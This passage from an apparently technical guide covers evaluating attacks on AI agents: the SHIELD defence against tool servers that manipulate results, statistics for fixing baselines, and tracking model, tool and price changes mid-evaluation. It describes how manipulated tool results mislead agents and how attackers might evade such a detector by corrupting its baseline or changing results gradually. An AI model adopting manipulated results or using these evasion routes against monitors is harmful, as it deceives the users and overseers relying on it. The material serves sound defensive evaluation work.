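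The defence, called SHIELD, sits between the server and the agent. It learns from early calls what the server's results normally look like, then blocks later results that differ too much, with signs such as missing fields, unusual numbers of records or values far outside the early range. Unlike a resource baseline, which describes the agent's behaviour over many runs, SHIELD's baseline describes a tool's results within a single session. Both baselines fail if the data they are learned from are already corrupt.

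Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested six models on 360 tasks, with at most 15 tool calls per session. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer adopted the manipulated result, and excluded sessions in which the agent never received one. With the defence, the average attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 42.7%.

The benefit varied widely by type of task. In web-browsing tasks the success rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8%, but in tasks on software repositories it fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. One explanation in the paper is that repository results are large and have many fields, which makes the baseline noisier. SHIELD also flagged an average of 7.7% of harmless calls. If these errors were independent, a harmless session of 15 calls would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. They probably cluster in certain tasks, so the true figure may be lower.

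The paper argues that a server that attacks immediately may corrupt the baseline SHIELD learns from. If the server waits, perhaps to get through the checks made before an operator approves it, SHIELD has clean data to compare with the later attack, which makes the attack easier to detect.

SHIELD uses the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the early values. If an immediate attack made more than a quarter of those values too high, the upper end of the range would itself be a manipulated value, and later values of the same size would look ordinary.

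However, the test does not establish this, because every attack began after an honest period, and although the length of that period varied, the paper does not report success rates by length. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose that comparison as a next experiment. They acknowledge that a patient attacker could change the results slowly enough to keep each step below the threshold. In their test, SHIELD reduced the success of gradual manipulation from 77.1% to 40.5%, close to the 38.3% it reached against sudden reversals of meaning (down from 87.9%). But a session of 15 calls leaves little room for slow change, so this result is weak evidence about an attack spread over months.

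Learning the baseline from the attacker's own tool has another weakness. The attacker controls the server from the first call, and the early results are accurate only because the attacker has chosen not to alter them. A baseline recorded beforehand with a trusted copy of the tool would not depend on that choice.

### What clinical trials allow after unblinding

Even with uncontaminated data, an evaluator can spoil the comparison by choosing the baseline too late. Suppose an attack has no effect, and the evaluator compares the attacked runs with clean runs from five different weeks, with every set the same size and drawn from the same distribution. At the usual 5% level, at least one of the five comparisons will show a significant difference about 18% of the time. Real weeks also differ in their workload, which gives the evaluator more varied baselines to choose from. An evaluator who looks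 at all five comparisons and then picks the week that seems "most comparable" may bias the result while sincerely believing in that reason.

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. In a blinded trial, the people who handle the data don't know which patients received the drug and which received the comparison treatment until the blind is broken. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of medicines regulators and drug companies, says researchers should finish the analysis plan before they break the blind and keep formal records of when they did each. It also says that only results from analyses envisaged in the trial's protocol, including its amendments, can count as confirmatory.

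The baseline record in an attack evaluation corresponds to the analysis plan in a clinical trial, which is fixed before anyone sees the results. Replacing the baseline after the evaluator has seen how the attacked runs turned out resembles picking a different comparison group once it is clear which patients recovered.

Under the guideline, researchers may run later analyses, but they should strictly separate these from the planned work in the report and distinguish decisions made before anyone saw the treatment codes from those made afterwards. An evaluator who finds a better baseline can likewise report the planned ratio first and the new one as exploratory.

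Removing individual runs needs similar care. The US version of the guideline, FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998), names exclusions based on knowledge of patients' outcomes as a possible source of bias. ICH accepts that researchers can exclude patients who failed an entry criterion without risking bias, but only under four conditions. They translate readily to runs:

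- The fault was measurable before the attack could influence the run.
- The evaluator can detect it completely objectively.
- Clean and attacked runs receive equal scrutiny.
- The evaluator excludes every run with the fault.

Dropping a few expensive clean runs after a disappointing result would usually fail the third and fourth conditions, because nobody has checked the cheap runs for the same fault. If the plan has no rule for outliers, ICH recommends doing one analysis with the actual values and at least one other that removes or reduces the outliers' effect, then discussing how the results differ.

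ICH also advises against adjusting the main analysis for anything measured after patients were assigned to a treatment, since the treatment may have affected the measurement. Choosing a new baseline of clean runs with as many turns as the attacked runs would be the same mistake, because the attack may have added some of those turns.

Blinding is less useful for agents than for patients. A reviewer who sees 200 tool calls on a five-call task can tell that the run was attacked, even if the labels are hidden. ICH asks for special care when the treatment's effects may be visible in the data. For attack evaluations, this is a good reason to fix the baseline before the first attacked run instead of relying on hidden labels.

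Researchers can legitimately change a clinical trial in response to its results if they planned for it. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft FDA guideline, covers trials whose size, patient group or treatment may change after an interim look at the data. The protocol has to specify the possible changes before the trial begins, and the analysis has to account for them. If researchers adjust the number of patients based on the estimated effect and then analyse the data as if they had not, the risk of a false positive can more than double. An attack evaluation can plan for extra clean runs in the same way.

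Unlike medical researchers, evaluators of agents can start again. If the baseline turns out to be wrong, they can write a new plan, repeat both the clean and the attacked runs, and treat the old results as a pilot. At $1.84 per run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 200 clean and 200 attacked runs would cost about $740. Long tasks can cost far more, but for many evaluations repeating the runs is easier than settling a dispute over which clean runs should count.

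### A new limit makes old runs incomparable

A one-sided change often begins as a sensible response to the attack. For example, an operator who sees runs of 30 calls might set a limit of 22 and tell the agent about it in its instructions. The change is one-sided even though the limit applies to every later run, because the attacked runs already in the log took place without it. The limit also changes clean behaviour, since an agent that knows it has only 22 calls may skip a second check or combine two searches.

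Here are invented averages for all four combinations:

| | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 20 | 16 |
| Attacked runs | 30 | 21 |

Comparing within a column gives a valid ratio. The attack multiplies tool calls by 1.5 (30/20) without the limit and by about 1.3 (21/16) with it. Comparing the old attacked runs with the new clean ones gives 30/16, or 1.9, which combines the effect of the attack with the effect of the limit. Comparing the new attacked runs with the old clean ones gives 21/20, or 1.05. An operator could mistake this for proof that the limit had almost eliminated the attack's effect, even though the attack still adds five calls to each run.

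Sometimes the evaluator can repair the old data. If the harness stops a run at 22 calls and the agent never learns of the limit, its first 22 calls should be the same as before, so the evaluator can cut the old traces off at that point and recount the calls. In the example, the old clean runs would then average about 19.5 calls. The repair fails if the agent knows about the limit, because it may behave differently from the first call. The old traces also can't show whether an agent that knew it was running out of calls would still have finished the task.

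The operator needs all four cells to judge the limit as a defence. The limit reduces the calls added by the attack from 10 to 5, but it also removes 4 calls from the average clean run. If those calls were wasteful, removing them is an extra benefit. If they were the agent's final checks, the limit has reduced the added calls partly by making ordinary work worse, and clean runs should have a lower success rate with the limit than without it.

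## What to do when the model, tools or prices change during the evaluation

A frozen baseline describes the system at the time of the clean runs. If the model, harness or tools change afterwards, comparing later runs with the baseline attributes the effects of those changes to the attack. This is a valid objection to freezing a baseline, and the most serious one.

Suppose clean runs average 40,000 tokens and attacked runs 120,000. The model provider then releases an update that makes the agent check its work more often, and the averages rise to 50,000 and 150,000. The evaluator can compare the new attacked runs with the old baseline or with concurrent clean runs, which take place in the same period and under the same conditions as the attacked runs:

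| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 120,000 / 40,000 | 3.00 |
| After the update, old baseline | 150,000 / 40,000 | 3.75 |
| After the update, concurrent clean runs | 150,000 / 50,000 | 3.00 |
| After the update, no attack, old baseline | 50,000 / 40,000 | 1.25 |

With the old baseline, the attack seems stronger than before, although its relative effect has not changed. The error is worse in the last row, where even an attack that does nothing would appear to raise token use by 25%.

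The true ratio stays at 3 here only because the update raised both averages in proportion. If the attack always added 80,000 tokens, attacked runs would average 130,000 after the update. The ratio would then fall to 2.6 when measured against concurrent clean runs, but appear to rise to 3.25 when measured against the old baseline.

### The rule and its numbers

A baseline consists of a rule and the numbers it produces, so evaluators can keep the rule fixed and still bring the numbers up to date. For example, the rule might be to run each of 200 listed tasks once without the attack, exclude only runs interrupted by a fault in the test machine, and use the 95th percentile of token use as the threshold. This might give a threshold of 72,000 tokens before the update and 90,000 after it.

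The evaluator should use a versioned baseline, which keeps one rule for the whole evaluation and a separate set of numbers for each version of the system. A version is a particular combination of model, harness, tools, data and limits. The evaluator therefore adds the figure of 90,000 to the record and leaves the 72,000 unchanged.

If the evaluator defines in advance what counts as a new version, collecting new clean runs doesn't let them pick a convenient comparison group. The trigger for new clean runs should be something the attack cannot cause, such as a release note or a new version number. A sudden rise in the cost of live runs doesn't qualify, because the attack may have caused it.

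### Three designs

| Design | Source of the clean runs | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen historical baseline | A fixed period before the first attacked run | Goes out of date when the system changes | Systems that the evaluator can keep unchanged |
| Concurrent clean runs in random order | The same days as the attacked runs | Extra cost, and attacked runs may disturb clean ones | Experiments with hosted models or live tools |
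| Rolling baseline | The most recent traffic | Attacked runs can contaminate it | Monitors of agents whose work keeps changing |

A historical baseline works well when the evaluator runs a downloaded model on their own machines, with saved copies of the tools and their data. It is also the right choice for questions about change over time, such as whether an agent costs more than it did in March.

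For most experiments with a commercial model, concurrent clean runs are a better comparison group than earlier ones. The earlier runs are still useful for deciding how many runs to do and setting provisional thresholds. Comparing them with the concurrent runs shows how much the system has changed.

The operator of a production monitor wants to know whether a run is unusual for the agent as it works today, so the monitor's baseline may need updating even when an experiment's baseline must stay fixed. Suppose the median clean run uses 40,000 tokens and the logarithm of token use has a standard deviation of 0.3, the planning figure for coding agents. A threshold at the 99th percentile is then about 80,000 tokens. If an update to the agent raises the median to 50,000 and the operator keeps the old threshold, the monitor flags nearly 6% of clean runs instead of 1%. With 1,000 clean runs a day,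 that is almost 60 false alarms instead of 10, and the operator may start to ignore them.

An experimenter wants to know what the attack did to a particular version of the model. That answer stays correct when the provider releases another version, so there is no reason to replace the clean runs it is based on.

Operators can keep some of the protection of a frozen baseline by updating the monitor only after a dated release and using only clean runs from an isolated copy for the update. They should compare each new baseline with the first one as well as the previous one, because small changes compound. Ten updates that each raise normal token use by 10% multiply it by about 2.6 in total.

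### Why the order should be random

Even when the clean and attacked runs take place in the same week, an update can distort the comparison if all the clean runs come first. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 clean runs and then 100 attacked runs, and an unnoticed update arrives between the two groups. The measured ratio of attacked to clean token use is then 3.75. If the evaluator instead mixes the clean and attacked runs evenly and the update arrives halfway through, the clean runs average 45,000 tokens and the attacked runs 135,000, so the ratio is still 3.

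A practical method is to run each task twice in close succession, once clean and once under attack, and toss a coin to decide which run goes first. An unnoticed change then falls between the two runs of only one or two pairs, and affects both runs equally in the others.

Pairing runs by task removes the differences between tasks, but it does not remove the effect of a change that affects every run in a period unless the paired runs are also matched in time. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of measurement failures in an agent benchmark, reports this limitation in its own results. It ran three variants of an agent in one batch but took two of the comparison conditions from batches at least a day earlier. The provider offered no fixed model version, so the study could not rule out a change between the batches.

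*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) illustrates how much the order of measurements can affect timing results. It measured a shared model server at three levels of competing load, first in separate blocks and later with the levels interleaved. The three levels ranked the same both times, but at the highest load the interleaved average was only about half the block average. The paper considers modest drift over time a possible reason, but with 15 rounds per level it does not claim to have established this. Either design would have been enough to identify the worst condition, but a reported amplification factor could have been wrong by a factor of two.

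Concurrent runs can also interfere with each other. Suppose a clean run takes 60 seconds on its own and an attacked run takes 120. If the attacked runs overload a shared server and add 20 seconds to every run, the ratio of attacked to clean time falls from 2 to 140/80 = 1.75. The two kinds of run should therefore alternate within the same hours without overlapping, or use separate copies of the tools.

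Evaluators may want to add old clean runs to the concurrent ones to get a larger sample. Medical researchers face the same choice in platform trials, which add new treatments while under way and compare them with a shared control group. Patients who joined the control group before a treatment was added are that treatment's non-concurrent controls. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) tests ways of including their data, using simulated trials with and without trends over time.

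For an agent, adding clean runs from before an update often does more harm than good. Suppose an evaluation has 100 attacked runs of one task, 100 concurrent clean runs, and 300 clean runs from before an update. If log cost has a standard deviation of 0.3, adding the old runs reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.042 to 0.034. But if the update raised clean costs by 25%, adding them also makes the estimated ratio of attacked to clean cost 18% too high. This bias is about five times the standard error, so the estimate would look more precise but be wrong.

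### Changes behind an unchanged name

Between March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code altered how the agent behaved while the models kept their names. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

| Dates | Change | Effect relevant to a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Lower latency and less token use |
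| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | Odd tool choices and less reuse of the cache |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words | Shorter output, and a 3% drop in one quality evaluation |

An evaluator with clean runs from February and attacked runs from mid-March would probably have underestimated the attack's effect on token use, because the lower default reasoning effort reduced token use only in the attacked runs. Setting the reasoning effort explicitly in both groups would have avoided this. The bug would have been harder to deal with, because a benchmark that runs every task straight through never leaves a session idle for an hour. Its baseline could have stayed the same while production costs rose. Anthropic believes the lost cache reuse explains why some users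 reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

All three changes were in the software around the model and did not affect direct use through the API. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. An outside evaluator with a few dozen runs would have had little chance of finding the cause.

Models behind an API can change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

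*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes in a model served through an API. A program sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some providers also return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the program averages ten responses from each of two periods and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. Checking one model every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. An earlier project that monitored five APIs with a benchmark stopped after 40 days because of the cost, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

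Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) for more than four months. For six of the ten providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at random at those rates, a four-week evaluation using one of these endpoints would have a 6% to 16% chance of including at least one change.

The method can't show whether a change matters for cost or tool calls. New hardware and tiny adjustments to the model can set it off, as can a replacement, so an alarm is a reason to make new clean runs and compare them. The method also works only where the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints did.

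Tools change as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded how 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers answered a fixed set of requests, and then repeated the same requests eleven times over 77 days. Seven tools changed by more than their ordinary variation, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same. The changes had different causes:

- Three weather tools returned new weather data, as they should.
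- A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation moved steadily away from its original answers. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 from day 55. Two other tools on the same server did not change at all.
- Three tools changed in a single step when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. The servers allowed a range of versions for one of their software libraries, and the reinstalled copies worded their error messages differently.

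The researchers first had to exclude ordinary variation. After one day, 12 tools differed from their first recording, but only four differed by more than their normal variation. The researchers later excluded a change in a file tool because it was caused by a renamed folder on their own machine. An automatic check with a fixed threshold flagged only three of the seven genuine changes, largely because some tools had just one recorded request.

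*ProbeID* measured what the tools returned, not what agents spent. Changes in tool output could plausibly affect spending, since a longer answer adds input to every later model call and an unfamiliar error message may lead to more retries. An evaluator could save a few dozen harmless requests for each tool and repeat them every week to know when to look for such effects.

### How long a baseline stays useful

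In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) estimate how quickly evidence about one deployed agent goes out of date. The agent interviews job applicants by video, and human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026. The agent's quality changed considerably even between the company's three releases of new versions. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current quality was as large as the biggest difference they observed around a release.

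They call this horizon imprecise, because it rests on a small number of sudden changes. Their scores also say nothing about cost. The formula behind the estimate can be applied to cost, though:

useful life in weeks = (D² − P) / q

Here D is the smallest change that matters, P is the baseline's sampling variance, and q is the variance that unexplained change adds each week. Suppose an evaluator cares about a 20% change in cost (D = 0.18 on the log scale) and the baseline has a standard error of 0.03 (P = 0.0009). The baseline is useful for about three weeks if normal cost drifts by about 10% a week (q = 0.01), and for about 13 weeks if it drifts by 5% a week (q = 0.0025). These drift rates are invented, but an evaluator can estimate the real one by repeating a small set of clean tasks every week.

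The formula describes gradual random drift, but a major update can invalidate a baseline immediately. The checks are therefore still necessary even if the baseline's calculated life is 13 weeks.

### A changed system or a changed measurement

A change in a measure may come from the instrument and not the agent. Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers' scores for the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the average scores stopped rising, although the agent was still improving. They could separate the two effects only because the reviewers had scored some batches in common.

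Many companies use one language model to score another's answers, and the provider may update this judge during the evaluation too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a way to detect such changes. In between new answers, the current judge keeps rescoring anchors, a fixed set of old answers with human scores. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones shifts, the judge has changed. If only the scores of new answers shift, the product has probably changed.

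Li replaced the judge with a different model partway through a stream of answers. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new answers, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 trials on the main dataset and in 50 of 60 on a second one. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method was correct in 110 of 120 trials on the main dataset. Using too few anchors can make the method misleading. In a test with an artificial shift in the judge's scores, 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 new answers, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 trials, although only the judge had changed.

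A simple daily check can raise false alarms. In the same paper, a common test that compares recent scores with the baseline after every new observation did so in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's method adjusts for repeated checking.

Human raters' standards also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They included only models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

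The researchers then looked at 18 models individually. The share of "both bad" votes in pairs that included a given model rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that change, which reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. The correction works because the drift was mostly common to all the models. Three models still had a significant upward trend after the correction, and one a downward trend.

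Both studies measure quality rather than cost or tool calls, so their figures don't apply to resource attacks, but their designs do. The equivalent of Li's anchors is a set of saved traces, which the evaluator can process again after any change to the logging or counting software. If a trace that used to contain 23 tool calls now contains 31, the counting has changed, because the saved trace is the same. If the saved traces give the same totals but new clean runs of the same tasks do not, the system has probably changed. Reprocessing saved traces doesn't test the part of the software that records new ones, so it helps to run the old and new loggers side by side for a few days.

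A set of reference tasks that the evaluator repeats without the attack is the equivalent of the unchanged pairs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting a measure with a fixed standard alongside one with a current standard. An evaluator could likewise report that attacked runs use three times as many tokens as today's clean runs, and that today's clean runs use 25% more tokens than those in the first baseline.

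### When a change arrives in the middle

The response to a change should be part of the plan before the first attacked run:

1. Stop both clean and attacked runs. Continuing with only one kind would create a one-sided difference.
2. Date the change as closely as possible, using release notes, version numbers, repeated tool requests and reference tasks.
3. Keep all the old results, including incomplete pairs, and label them with the old version.
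4. Make new clean runs by the same rule, alternating them in random order with new attacked runs.
5. Analyse each version separately and never pool the runs from the two periods.
6. Report both results, the date of the change and the evidence for it.

Working out when the change happened is often the hardest step. If the reference tasks looked normal on Tuesday morning and different on Wednesday morning, the evaluator should keep the runs made in between but leave them out of both comparisons. Reference tasks also need enough repeats to detect a change. With 20 runs of a task before the change, 20 after it, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in log cost, a 25% change is about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, but a 10% change is only about equal to it.

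Applying the same analysis to dates when nothing happened is a useful check. Zhang and Esposito did this with the dates of the model vendor's public launches, because those launches had not changed the models their agent used. In the Chatbot Arena data, jumps at major website changes averaged 1.6 points, about the same as at 36 arbitrary dates, so they were probably noise. An evaluator who finds similar jumps on ordinary days has not shown that a change took place.

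Pooling the periods can distort the result even if the attack has the same relative effect in both:

| Period | Clean runs | Attacked runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80, averaging 40,000 tokens | 20, averaging 120,000 | 3.0 |
| After the update | 20, averaging 50,000 tokens | 80, averaging 150,000 | 3.0 |
| Pooled | 100, averaging 42,000 tokens | 100, averaging 144,000 | 3.4 |

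The pooled ratio is too high because most of the clean runs come from the cheaper period and most of the attacked runs from the more expensive one. If the plan requires one overall figure, the evaluator should calculate it from the two separate ratios.

### When only prices change

A price change usually requires no new runs. The evaluator can apply the old and new price tables to the saved token counts of both groups. The ratio may still change, because an attack can alter the mix of tokens. In an invented example, a clean run uses 30,000 input and 10,000 output tokens, an attacked run uses 60,000 of each, and input costs $4 per million tokens:

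| Output price per million | Clean run | Attacked run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.32 | $1.44 | 4.5 |
| $10 | $0.22 | $0.84 | 3.8 |

The agent behaves identically in both rows. The evaluator should keep using the plan's price table for the main result and add the other as an update.

If prices affect what the agent does, the evaluator needs new runs, not just a recalculation. Some harnesses send work to whichever model is cheapest, or stop a run when it reaches a dollar limit. With a limit of $1, the attacked run above would stop early at the old price but finish at the new one, so the price change counts as a change of version. The same applies if the provider changes how it divides text into tokens, because the old and new counts then measure different things.

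### When to restart and when the comparison is lost

If the provider still offers the old version, the evaluator can finish the evaluation on it. Otherwise, what they can save depends on the runs they already have:

| Runs made before the change | Old version still available | Old version gone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked | Finish the planned runs on the old version | Report the old comparison with a smaller sample |
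| Clean only | Make the attacked runs on the old version | Restart with new clean and attacked runs |
| Attacked only | Make the missing clean runs on the old version | The old comparison is lost |

The evaluator also needs to restart the evaluation if nobody can tell when the change happened, or if it affected only one of the two groups. If the remaining sample is too small to support the planned claim, the evaluator should describe the old result as inconclusive. If readers mainly want to know about the agent now in use, a restart is worthwhile even when the old comparison is complete.

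If an update makes the old version unavailable before all the clean runs are done, the evaluator can sometimes estimate the missing baseline. Suppose the old attacked runs cover 200 tasks and average 120,000 tokens, but the old clean runs cover only 20 of those tasks. On those 20, clean token use rose by 25% after the update. If new clean runs of all 200 tasks average 50,000 tokens, the old clean average was perhaps 50,000/1.25 = 40,000, and the ratio of attacked to clean token use was about 3. This assumes that the update affected the other 180 tasks in the same proportion, which nobody can check once the old version is gone. Without any old clean runs, the evaluator can report how many tokens the old attacked runs used, but not how much of that use the attack caused.
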